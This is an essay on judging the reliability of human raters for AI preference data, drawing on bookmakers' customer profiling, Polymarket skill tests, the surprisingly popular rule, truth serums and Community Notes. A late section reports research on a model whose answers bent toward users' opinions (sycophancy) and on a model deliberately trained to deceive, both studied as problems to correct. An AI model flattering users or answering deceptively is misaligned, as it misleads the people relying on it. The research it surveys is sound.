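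A bookmaker who can't tell which customers are informed can still protect the business by offering everyone worse odds. Paul and Weinbach (2008) cite studies of horse racing by the economist Hyun Song Shin, which suggested that bookmakers set prices away from unbiased forecasts for this reason. A simplified calculation shows how it works. Suppose a fraction $z$ of the money comes from insiders who know which horse will win, and the other customers bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning, $p_i$. If the bookmaker's odds imply a probability $\pi_i$ for horse $i$, a winning £1 bet returns $1/\pi_i$, and the expected payout per pound staked is

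$$\sum_i \frac{p_i\,[z + (1-z)\,p_i]}{\pi_i}$$

For a fixed total of the $\pi_i$, the payout is smallest when each $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{z p_i + (1-z)p_i^2}$. With 2% insiders, this rule raises the implied probability of a horse with a 2% chance by 39% relative to that of a horse with a 50% chance. The bookmaker worsens the odds most on long shots because insiders' bets on them cost it the most.

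Every customer pays for this protection. The nearest equivalent in preference learning is label smoothing, which discounts every rater's labels equally. Profiling instead lets a bookmaker or developer treat people differently according to their records.

### Cutting stakes or learning from winners

Britain's Gambling Commission has published data on how often bookmakers act on these profiles. Rhodes (2025), in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK*, reports that large online operators had restricted 4.31% of active accounts for commercial reasons (643,779 of 14,923,840). They had reduced the maximum stake on 62% of the restricted accounts and closed 52%, with many accounts in both groups. Of the accounts with reduced stakes, 59% had a limit below a tenth of the usual maximum.

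Winning customers were more likely to face restrictions, but the relationship was loose. About 47% of restricted accounts were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25% of all active accounts. If these percentages apply to the whole sample, the operators restricted about 8% of the accounts in profit and 3% of those in loss, so most winners could bet freely. Bookmakers may be acting on better evidence than profit, such as the closing line. They may also be restricting many people with no special knowledge. The published data can't distinguish these explanations.

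Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues, in *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*, quote a newspaper report of a bookmaker that raised a customer's maximum bet after she lost £23,000 in a day. The next day she won £47,000, and the bookmaker cut her maximum on racing to £1. Two days of results are almost no evidence of skill, so the bookmaker either reacted to luck or saw something in the bets themselves.

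Grant and colleagues compare two kinds of bookmaker. Traditional European firms seldom change their odds and restrict customers who seem informed. Newer firms, many of them based in Asia, accept those customers and adjust the odds instead. In the 24 hours before a match, the traditional bookmaker Ladbrokes changed its odds 0.8 times on average, while SBOBet, one of the newer firms, changed them 5.4 times.

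Pinnacle, another of the newer firms, has a "Winners Welcome" policy and says it needs "sharp players to help tighten our odds". An informed customer may win money from Pinnacle, but the customer's bets show where the odds are wrong. For that reason, Grant and colleagues expected firms like this to have the more accurate odds.

The traditional approach leaves some mistakes uncorrected. In 545 of 2,132 soccer matches, odds differed enough between bookmakers that a customer could, in theory, have guaranteed a profit by betting on every outcome. In practice, restrictions generally prevented this.

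Pinnacle is the better example for a developer. An informed rater costs the developer nothing beyond the usual fee, and each accurate label improves the reward model. The developer should therefore do the reverse of what traditional bookmakers do, giving more weight to informed raters and less to uninformed ones. Just as a bookmaker can cut a customer's maximum stake to 90% or to 1% of the usual limit, a developer can lower a rater's weight partly instead of choosing between full trust and dismissal.

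### Separating skill from luck

Among thousands of customers, some will have excellent records by luck. In April 2026, Gomez-Cram and colleagues released a test designed to account for this. They used all of Polymarket's transactions from 2023 to 2025, which covered 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion in trades.

As Nechepurenko explains, the test keeps an account's choice of events, prices, trade sizes and timing, and randomizes only whether the account bought or sold. All trades on the same event change direction together, because someone who bets both for one candidate and against the other has made a single decision. The researchers repeated the randomization 10,000 times for each account. They called an account a skilled winner if its actual profit exceeded at least 95% of the simulated profits.

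Only 3.14% of accounts passed, and up to 5% would pass if everyone guessed, so the pass rate alone is not evidence of skill. Repeating the test gives better evidence. When the researchers classified accounts on some events and tested them again on others, 44% of the accounts classified as skilled passed again, compared with about 5% expected for lucky guessers. At least 41% of the accounts that passed the first test must therefore have had real skill, and the share would be higher if some skilled accounts failed the second test.

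Profit was much less informative. Accounts that made money without passing the test collected 69% of all gains on the platform.

Passing the test doesn't show what kind of knowledge an account's owner has. Nechepurenko points out that a sports bettor who reads injury news quickly, an analyst of cryptocurrency data and an official with state secrets can all be skilled winners. Politics and sports each account for more than a third of the trading volume, and cryptocurrency for almost a fifth, so one score for the whole platform mixes different kinds of knowledge. The researchers also haven't released their classifications or code, so others can't easily check the results. They chose the second set of events at random, so the 44% shows that skill extends to other events but not that it lasts into later years.

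The main analysis also leaves out accounts with fewer than ten events, because skill can't be told apart from luck in a short record. This means it can't identify someone who trades once on a secret. Three accounts that made suspicious bets on the Venezuelan operation came out as lucky. To catch such traders, Gomez-Cram and colleagues separately flagged accounts that opened within a week before an event, traded only on that event, made at least $1,000 and then stopped. They found 1,950 such accounts. Some may belong to new users curious about a famous event, but nobody has measured how many.

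*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026), another study of Polymarket, is more cautious about lasting skill. It found that performance persisted only modestly from month to month, and that this might reflect which accounts remained in the sample. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them, so some of their profit may come from patience rather than knowledge. A developer can measure raters' skill more easily, because raters can't choose their prices and a question with a known answer tests only their judgment.

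### Unrepresentative traders and accurate prices

Weighting raters by their records makes the group less representative, but that doesn't necessarily make its judgments worse. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) tested a similar question with data from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. In 2024, 86% of Kalshi's election traders were men and half were under 30, yet its prices were more accurate than every poll-based forecast of the presidential race and of the seven battleground states.

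Trading data cast doubt on critics' suspicion that traders' politics had pushed up Donald Trump's price. Volume came from areas that were only 28% Republican on average, yet 60% of it went to Republican positions. People who traded just once behaved more like supporters and put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to their local politics.

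Crane and Strumpf conclude that people who trade for profit set the price, so it matters little whether they resemble voters. They compare Kalshi with PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract. In PredictIt's 2016 presidential market, registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans put 58%. The limit seems to have hurt PredictIt's forecasts in 2024. The table gives average squared errors for the national race, so lower is better.

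| Forecaster in 2024 | Error |
|---|---|
| Four markets without PredictIt's limit, including Kalshi | 0.166–0.185 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 |
| Three models based on polls | 0.241–0.252 |

This evidence comes from one election night, and many of the contracts depended on the same national swing in votes. Kalshi also did worse than FiveThirtyEight's model on 24 House races, which attracted less than $250,000 in total. Because Crane and Strumpf inferred traders' politics from their home zip codes, they could have missed a weak link between an active trader's own views and trades.

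Ordinary preference data resembles PredictIt more than Kalshi, because a rater who knows the answer still gets only one vote. On factual questions, a developer can get closer to Kalshi's result by giving more weight to raters whose past answers have been accurate. This doesn't apply to questions that the public has the authority to settle.

### A procedure for raters

The betting and prediction-market methods suggest a procedure with five steps:

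1. Mix anchor comparisons into each rater's ordinary work without announcing them.
2. Later, ask experts to judge a random sample of the ordinary comparisons without seeing the rater's choices.
3. Keep a separate score for each domain, such as medicine or programming.
4. Compare each score with what guessing or following a cue would produce.
5. Test the raters who pass on new items, and rely on the second score.

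The anchors have to be balanced by length. Suppose the longer answer is better in 40% of comparisons. A rater who always picks the shorter answer would then be right 60% of the time without reading anything. The developer can prevent this by making the longer answer the better one in exactly half of the anchors.

Raters could be scored by the profit they would make from betting at prices set by the crowd, which might seem closer to bookmaking. If 80% of the crowd picks the longer answer, a bet on it costs 0.80, a bet on the shorter answer costs 0.20, and a correct bet returns 1.

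| Rater | Right on ordinary comparisons | Average profit per bet | Right on balanced anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 0.45 | 90% |
| Guesser | 50% | 0.00 | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 40% | −0.40 | 50% |
| Always picks the shorter answer | 60% | 0.40 | 50% |

The rater who always picks the shorter answer earns almost as much against the crowd as the expert does, by exploiting the crowd's mistakes, just as Levitt's bookmakers profited from bettors' biases. A rater can do this without understanding the answers, but accuracy on balanced anchors separates this rater from the expert.

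In the second step, the expert's verdict serves as the closing line. It comes after the rater's choice, so the rater can't copy it. Experts also make mistakes, which lowers the apparent accuracy of a good rater. If the expert is right 90% of the time and the rater 75%, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 70% of comparisons. A developer who knows the expert's accuracy can work back to 75%:

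$$\frac{0.70 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.75$$

If experts and raters both favor neat formatting, they will agree too often and this calculation will overestimate the rater. Expert verdicts are therefore a weaker check than verifiable facts. The sample also needs to be random, because if experts review only disputed comparisons, raters get no credit for usually being right on easy ones.

Scoring by domain addresses the weakness of Polymarket's single score, but separate scores need more data. If a rater gets 18 of 30 medical anchors right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%. Developers could also let raters pick their topics and use those choices as a clue, as bookmakers do with customers' choice of markets. Someone who chooses only cardiology questions may know the subject, and developers can check this with a few anchors.

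The comparison with chance works like the randomization test on Polymarket. The developer keeps the anchors a rater saw, replaces the rater's choices with coin flips, and repeats this many times to see what scores guessers would get. The developer should randomize anchors that depend on the same fact together, as the Polymarket test does with trades on one event. Otherwise, if 150 anchors test only 30 facts, five times each, a rater who happens to know a few of those facts can look broadly informed.

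### How many anchors a rater needs

A developer needs about 150 independent anchors to distinguish a rater who is right 60% of the time from a guesser. The passing score is then 86 correct answers, which a guesser reaches slightly less than 5% of the time and a rater with 60% accuracy reaches just over 75% of the time.

The number of anchors needed falls quickly as rater accuracy rises. The table gives the number needed to pass about 80% of raters at each accuracy level while passing no more than about 5% of guessers. The middle column gives the reward gap at which an ideal rater would have that accuracy under the Bradley–Terry model.

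| Rater's accuracy on the anchors | Corresponding reward gap | Anchors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 620 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 150 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 37 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 15 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 8 |

Developers can therefore save a lot of effort by choosing anchors with clear answers. But anchors whose answers are obvious to everyone show only which raters are paying attention. To find experts, developers need questions whose answers are clear only to people who know the subject.

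When many raters take a test, some guessers will pass by chance and look like experts. Suppose 5% of guessers pass, and a group of 1,000 raters contains 20 real experts, each with 60% accuracy, and 980 guessers. About 16 experts and 49 guessers will pass, so about three quarters of the apparent experts are guessers.

A second test removes most of the guessers who passed the first. If the 65 raters who passed each judge 150 new anchors, about 13 experts and 2 or 3 guessers pass again. This adds fewer than 10,000 judgments to the 150,000 in the first round. The developer could instead use a single test with a passing score so high that even one of 1,000 guessers would rarely pass, but that would take about 560 anchors per rater. Both methods miss some experts, and the two-stage test misses about 7 of the 20.

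The developer should also discard the first score when setting weights. Everyone who passed the first round, including the guessers, got at least 57% right, because the test selected people who did well that day. The second score doesn't have this problem if the developer uses it for everyone who took the second test, not only those who passed.

The cost depends on whether raters can judge the same items. If 1,000 raters judge the same 150 anchors, the developer needs to establish only 150 answers but pays for 150,000 judgments that add nothing to the training data. If experts check 150 of each rater's ordinary comparisons, those judgments remain useful for training, but the developer may need up to 150,000 expert verdicts. Covering five domains multiplies the number of anchor judgments or expert verdicts by five.

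### Checking commitment instead of correctness

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues are pessimistic about expert checks. They calculate how many labels a company must inspect to tell a rater who judges every item carefully from one who judges only some carefully and guesses the rest. On three of four preference datasets, this takes 100 to 500 labels per rater, even if the inspector knows exactly how likely people are to prefer each answer. The fourth dataset needs far fewer because most of its comparisons have a clear winner. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this many expert checks could hire the experts to label the data instead, but would then have to check the experts.

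Their alternative is to show raters some comparisons twice and see whether they choose the same answer. A rater who is careful a fraction $\eta$ of the time repeats a choice with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where $\delta$ allows for careful raters who sometimes change their minds. To see why this is more efficient, suppose people split 70 to 30 on every comparison, and the developer wants to tell a rater who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time.

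| What the developer checks | Always careful | Careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with one expert, who also splits 70 to 30 | 58% | 56% | 5,900 |
| Agreement with the majority of a large panel | 70% | 66% | 850 |
| Agreement with the rater's own earlier choice, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 70 |

Self-consistency needs far fewer checks because it removes the differences of taste between the rater and the expert. But like other consistency tests, it can't catch a rater who always picks the longer answer. The numbers in the table apply to matters of taste. Anchors make the task easier for questions of fact, because the developer can choose ones that an informed rater nearly always gets right.

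The choice of check also affects how well bonuses work. Under linear pay, the company's shortfall shrinks as the number of checks grows, and Liu and colleagues show that the information in each check matters just as much. In the example above, a repeated item provides about 160 times as much information as one expert's verdict about a rater who is nearly always careful. A company that pays for consistency would therefore need few checks to encourage effort, though this would not encourage accuracy.

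Neither repeated items nor anchors suit ordinary chatbot users, who write their own questions and have no duty to answer twice. Cai and Li get around this by showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ prefers it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

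The developer needs only an estimate of $\mu$, which Cai and Li suggest getting from a few tens of comparisons labeled by engineers or language experts. The estimate serves as a reference point for the average of many comparisons, so the developer doesn't need to know which answer is better in any particular one. If $\mu$ is 0.74, about 25 choices are enough to tell a fully attentive user from one who clicks at random, but no number is enough if the two models are equally good.

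Cai and Li tested the method with 400 simulated users who each made 50 choices. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a language model on their labels. Its win rate against the starting model was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on everyone's labels. The gain disappeared when the same model wrote both answers.

The simulations leave out shared bias, because an existing reward model made the attentive users' choices and inattentive users chose at random. In real data, the stronger model might also write longer answers, and anyone who prefers longer answers would then look attentive. A developer could reduce this risk by selecting pairs in which the stronger model's answer is no longer than the weaker one's. The method could also mistake a user's choices for guesses if that user asks only easy questions, because the two answers may usually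 be equally good.

### Anchors compared with agreement

Agreement scoring is cheaper because it can use labels the developer has already collected, provided several people judged the same comparisons. It works well when raters' errors are independent and many raters know something. Anchors are most useful when these conditions fail.

| | Agreement among raters | Anchors and expert verdicts |
|---|---|---|
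| Data needed | Overlapping judgments by several raters | Known answers and many checks per rater |
| Main cost | Extra labels on the same comparisons | Expert time, or judgments on items with known answers |
| Bias most raters share | Biased raters get high scores | Balanced anchors reveal it |
| A few experts among many guessers | Experts rarely meet one another | Each expert can pass alone |
| Easiest way to cheat | Follow the majority | Recognize the anchors |

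The row about rare experts matters most to a developer looking for specialist knowledge. Suppose 1% of raters are experts and the rest guess. An expert and a guesser agree half the time, as two guessers do, so only comparisons judged by at least two experts help identify the experts. With five randomly chosen raters per comparison, about one comparison in 1,000 has two experts. An expert's score on anchors, however, doesn't depend on who else judged them.

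Repeated items can reduce the number of anchors needed to find such people. A developer could first use a few repeated items with clear answers to remove raters who click at random, then test the remaining raters with the anchors. Filtering first by agreement with other raters could remove the experts.

Once scores affect pay or access to work, people will try to influence their scores. Informed bettors have a reason to look uninformed, so that bookmakers will keep taking their bets. Rhodes warns that restrictions may encourage customers to open multiple accounts. Spreading bets over new accounts leaves each one with too short a record to analyze. On Polymarket, six newly created accounts made about $1.2 million from bets placed in the hours before Iran's attack on Israel in October 2024.

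Raters have the opposite incentive, since they gain by looking informed. A guesser who recognizes one anchor in five and answers those correctly will score 60% on average, and will pass as often as a rater who is truly 60% accurate. Raters can recognize repeated anchors, share the answers, or consult a chatbot only when an item looks like a test. Developers can make this harder by replacing anchors often and drawing them from the same sources as ordinary comparisons. Later expert verdicts are harder to exploit, because any comparison might be checked and the sample is chosen only after the rating is done.

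If new accounts start with full weight, a rater with a poor record can also regain it by returning under a new name. The developer can prevent this by giving new accounts little weight until they have passed enough checks, but an expert who labels for only one afternoon will then have almost no influence on the reward model.

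## Finding an informed minority without known answers

Anchor comparisons require someone who already knows the right answer. When nobody does, a modeler can also ask each rater to predict how the other raters will choose. Experts often know which mistake the crowd will make, so these predictions can reveal the mistake even when the experts are outvoted.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes selecting the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose raters predict, on average, that 75% of them will prefer answer A to answer B, but only 65% do. B gets 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the rule selects B.

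To see why B might really be better, suppose A is the longer answer and raters know how people respond to length. If A is better, 85% of raters will choose it. If B is better, 65% will choose A anyway. Before reading, raters consider the two cases equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, a rater who then prefers A thinks there is a 57% chance that A is better, so predicts that 76% will choose A. A rater who prefers B predicts that 71% will choose A.

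| | Votes for A | Average prediction for A | Majority selects | Rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 85% | 75.5% | A | A |
| B is better | 65% | 74.5% | A | B |

The raters need to know the 85% and 65% figures, but the modeler doesn't. These raters resemble the length-biased population in the worked example for FactorBT.

Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule works for questions with two possible answers if the following conditions hold:

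- There are unlimited respondents, and not all of them vote for the right answer.
- They start with the same beliefs and know how people would vote if each answer were right.
- Once the right answer is fixed, each person's evidence is an independent draw from the same distribution.
- They apply Bayes' theorem correctly and report honestly.

Under these conditions, an answer gets more votes when it is right than when it is wrong. Each person's prediction is an average of those two vote shares, weighted by how likely the person thinks each case is. The average prediction for the right answer is therefore lower than its actual share. A shared preference for longer answers doesn't break the independence condition, because the 85% and 65% already include its effect.

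Asking raters how sure they are can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical populations of ideal respondents, one judging whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and the other whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
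| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

Any method that uses only votes and confidence has to give the same verdict on both questions, so it gets one of them wrong.

In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec contrasts this approach with treating a crowd's errors as random noise. Some evidence is widely known, while other evidence is known mainly to small groups. For example, most people know that Philadelphia is a big city, but fewer know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

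### How the rule performed with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items covering state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items where they also measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

The art study comes closest to the problem of shared bias. People assume that most artworks are cheap, and each vote reflects that assumption. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals had only a 10% chance of doing so. The rule corrected this by lowering the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

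On factual questions, the rule cut errors by 48% for state capitals but by only 14% for trivia. Only the trivia study used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. Of all the studies' participants, these workers are probably the most similar to people who label preference data. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the trivia items, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. Predictions this close to 50% leave the rule little room to depart from the majority. The workers may have put less thought into predicting, or the questions may have given them little idea of how others would vote.

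Lazy predictions could easily make the rule fail in the length example. If 40% of raters predict an even split without thinking, the average prediction falls from 75% to 65%, and B loses its advantage.

The rule also needs many votes on each comparison. In the length example, with predictions from ideal raters, the rule selects B whenever fewer than 75% choose A. If A and B are each better half the time, the rule is right about 70% of the time with five raters per comparison, and a majority vote is right about 60% of the time. With 60 raters, the rule is right about 95% of the time, while the majority vote falls to about 50% because it almost always selects the longer answer. MultiPref has only four raters per comparison, which is still more than many preference datasets have.

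Developers might not have to collect every possible prediction. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the surprisingly popular rule from single answers to rankings by asking people for partial votes and predictions. In their experiments, even a little prediction data helped the extended rule outperform traditional voting methods.

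### When raters misjudge the crowd

For the rule to find the informed minority's answer, the minority has to know that it is a minority. In the length example, B's supporters predict that 71% will choose A. If they instead assumed that most people agree with them and predicted less than 44% for A, the rule would select A instead of B. An expert on heart drugs who doesn't know how laypeople read medical answers could therefore be right about the answer and still not help the rule find it.

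Overconfidence among the majority causes the opposite error. Suppose A is better, and its supporters find this so obvious that they predict 95% will agree. The average prediction is then 91%, but A gets only 85%, so the rule wrongly selects B.

*The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) allows for mistakes in predictions by adding an error term that averages zero regardless of what the person believes about the answer. This term covers rounding and random misjudgment, but not a tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own view.

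The rule can also fail because nobody has the relevant evidence. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered 50 questions about the process behind an AI model's written reasoning. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. The rule could help if some of the dissenters understood the process, but predictions would add nothing if they were all guessing.

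On questions of taste, there is no special reason to think the surprisingly popular answer is right. If people underestimate how many others like short answers, the rule may select the shorter of two answers even though most raters sincerely prefer the longer one.

Finally, raters might lie. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the rule was designed for people who don't act strategically. In the length example, if one rater in eight supports A and falsely predicts that nobody will choose it, the average prediction for A drops just below 65% and A wins.

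### Paying for honest reports

Prelec had already published a payment rule that discourages such lies, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. It pays people for giving answers that turn out to be surprisingly common and for predicting others accurately. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the score of a rater who chooses answer $k$, with equal weight on the two parts, as

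$$\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \sum_j \bar x_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

Here $\bar x_j$ is the share of raters who chose answer $j$, $\bar y_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it, and $y_j$ is this rater's own prediction. If A gets 65% of the votes and $\bar y$ is 75% for A and 25% for B, a rater scores 0.34 on the first part for choosing B and −0.14 for choosing A. The second part is 0 for a rater who predicted 65% for A, −0.02 for one who predicted 75%, and −0.43 for one who predicted 95%. A rater who predicted 0% for A gets an infinite penalty.

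If a very large group shares the same starting beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The developer doesn't need to know those beliefs. But the payment encourages honesty rather than accuracy, so, like a bonus for consistency, it doesn't correct a sincere preference for longer responses.

There are other equilibria. If all raters agree to choose the longer answer every time and to predict that everyone will, they all score zero. Honest raters' scores also add up to zero, so the group loses nothing by coordinating and doesn't have to read the answers. Raters who all report the opposite of what they believe also score as well as honest ones.

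Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, asks only for the answer. The developer works out what that answer implies about another rater's choice and pays according to how well this implied prediction turns out. To do this, the developer has to know the raters' starting beliefs. In the length example, choosing A implies a 76% chance that another rater also chooses A, and choosing B implies a 71% chance. If the payment is the logarithm of the probability given to the other rater's actual choice, the expected payments are:

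| Situation | Rater reports A | Rater reports B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater prefers A, others are honest | −0.547 | −0.554 |
| Rater prefers B, others are honest | −0.610 | −0.602 |
| Everyone always reports A | −0.270 | |

Honest reporting raises a rater's payment by only about 0.007 per comparison. If everyone always reports A, each rater gains about 0.3, roughly 40 times as much. Adding a fixed fee would make the payments positive without changing these differences.

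Later mechanisms score people across several tasks to prevent this. For example, a developer can take how often two raters agree on the same comparison and subtract how often their answers match on different comparisons. Raters who always click on the left then score zero. But raters who always choose the longer answer still look well informed if that answer appears on either side at random, because they agree every time on the same comparison and only half the time on different ones.

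### Tests on AI models

Recent experiments have applied these ideas to AI models instead of human raters. Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to make a small language model, SmolLM3-3B, less sycophantic. They gave it true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion, sampled 64 responses to each, and treated these as 64 respondents. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". The truth serum score was the training reward, so the method needed no answer key.

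Before training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of test questions. Training cut this to 4% and raised accuracy under this pressure from 80% to 93%. The method worked less well on four other models. Three showed no improvement on these questions under an ordinary prompt. The fourth improved by 9 points, but only after the researchers chose a version by hand, because their automatic procedure had selected one that always gave the same answer. Fine-tuning SmolLM3-3B on labeled examples cut its rate of changed answers to 1% and used about one eightieth as much computing as the method.

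It is also unclear why the method worked. Rewarding only the predictions helped nearly as much as using the full score. A variant called Robust BTS, which guarantees honesty even in small groups, did not significantly reduce sycophancy. Peer Truth Serum has weaker guarantees and uses no predictions, but it worked about as well as the original. It gives a larger reward for matching another response when the answer is rare, and Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that such larger rewards for rare answers drive the effect. They ran each version only once. In any case, the 64 responses came from one model, so the reward encourages that model to report its beliefs, including any consistent misconceptions.

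Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction with several models. A small "expert" model predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing another's, and the second participant earns the improvement:

$$\log P(\text{answer}_t \mid \text{answer}_s) - \log P(\text{answer}_t)$$

Here $s$ is the participant being scored and $t$ is the one whose answer the expert predicts. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it with DPO on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert had 135 million parameters, but its scores worked better than the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter AI judge.

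Three of the four participants were not told to deceive, so truthful answers were common. This setup resembles a few bad raters among many good ones more than a crowd with a shared bias. The method's theory assumes that participants share starting beliefs or that the pool is large and diverse, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied the surprisingly popular rule to AI raters and found that it did worse than a majority vote. In a simulation with two options and four raters whose accuracies ranged from 60% to 90%, the rule was right 79.9% of the time and the majority vote 85.1%.

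However, the raters in this version made no predictions. Ai and colleagues calculated the expected votes from how often the raters agreed across the whole dataset. With two options, this gives less weight to raters who usually agree with others. In one of their examples, two perfect raters vote against two guessers, and the rule picks the guessers' answer. The simulation also assumes that raters err independently and do better than chance, so there is no shared bias to correct. The original rule depends on people recognizing which questions will mislead the crowd, and agreement rates averaged over a dataset can't identify those questions.

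Ai and colleagues therefore reversed the adjustment, which gives more weight to raters who usually agree with others and makes the method a form of agreement scoring. It was 90.5% accurate in the simulation. With four AI models judging preference pairs from UltraFeedback, it was 73.3% accurate, compared with 72.2% for majority voting. The gain was similar on a harder set of multiple-choice questions, on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong answer. The reversed rule got 18.7% of these right, and majority voting got 17.2%. Another of their methods, which estimates each model's accuracy from agreement rates, got 24.8% right.

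Simply collecting more AI opinions doesn't solve the problem. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) polled models on five benchmarks and found no consistent gain in accuracy over a single answer, even at 25 times the cost. According to *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, one reason is that models often make the same mistakes.

None of these experiments asked human preference raters to predict one another's choices. A developer could test this cheaply by asking raters for these predictions on a few hundred comparisons where the better response is already known. The test should include comparisons in which the longer response is worse, to see whether raters who choose the shorter one expect to be outvoted.

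### Agreement across a divide

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, looks for informed judgments without asking for predictions. Contributors write notes that appear under posts and rate each other's notes. The system favors notes that are approved by people who usually disagree with each other. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that the data include about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and that X refits the model every hour.

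The model predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

$$\hat y_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) explains that a high rating can have three causes. The rater may be lenient ($i_u$), the note may really be helpful ($i_n$), or the rater and the note may lean the same way ($f_u f_n$). The system learns these leanings from the ratings, so nobody has to label raters or notes as left-wing or right-wing. It then judges notes mainly by $i_n$.

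Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp and 20% to the other, and a neutral rater would be midway between them. The last column of the table shows how often the neutral rater would approve of each note.

| Note | Larger camp approves | Smaller camp approves | All raters approve | Neutral rater approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% |
| Accurate and short | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
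| Less accurate but long | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A simple vote puts the partisan note first. The neutral score moves it to last place because the smaller camp dislikes it. But both camps like the long note equally, and the model cannot distinguish a taste that everyone shares from helpfulness, so the long note keeps its advantage and now ranks above the accurate one.

Even when raters differ in how strongly they hold a bias, removing it requires putting the neutral point in the right place. Suppose crowd raters favor length with a strength of 2 and experts don't favor it at all. If the neutral point is midway between them, it still favors length with a strength of 1, so half of the crowd's bias remains.

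The ratings alone don't determine where the neutral point is, just as votes alone can't separate quality from a shared bias. Community Notes sets the neutral point by penalizing large values of $i_n$ and large leanings. According to *Needs More Ratings*, the penalty on $i_n$ is five times the penalty on the leanings. The penalty on $i_n$ favors explanations in which helpfulness is unrelated to a note's side, while the penalty on raters' leanings favors explanations in which those leanings roughly cancel. In preference data, the leanings don't cancel if, for example, 90% of raters like long answers and the other 10% are neutral.

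A developer who used this method on preference data would also have to decide how many divides to model. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X models only one, to avoid overfitting, and expects to add more as its data grow. If raters differ most over politics or tone, a single divide will capture that difference, and a smaller disagreement over length will go largely uncorrected, even if the few raters who prefer short answers are right.

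## Training on the estimates and testing the result

A developer who has estimated raters' reliability can use the estimates to weight the labels, drop some raters, reverse the labels of raters who are usually wrong, or train separate reward models for groups that want different things. Each method can destroy information, and the usual test of a reward model may not reveal this.

### Weighting labels

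Suppose several raters judge the same comparison and their mistakes are independent. A rater who is right with probability $a$ multiplies the odds on the chosen answer by $a/(1-a)$. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best weight for that rater's vote is

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of 0, one who is right 55% of the time gets 0.2, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.2. If one 90% rater prefers answer A and five 55% raters prefer B, the totals are 2.2 for A and 1.0 for B. This gives A a 77% chance of being better, whereas a majority vote would pick B. It would take 11 of the 55% raters preferring B to outweigh the 90% rater.

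If the five weaker raters all follow one cue, such as length, four of their votes add no information to the first. Together the five should get the weight of one rater, 0.2, and A's chance rises to 88%. If their errors are only partly correlated, the formula that reduced nine AI models to about two independent votes gives a rough answer. With an error correlation of 0.5, five raters count as 1.7 independent votes and should get a combined weight of about 0.33.

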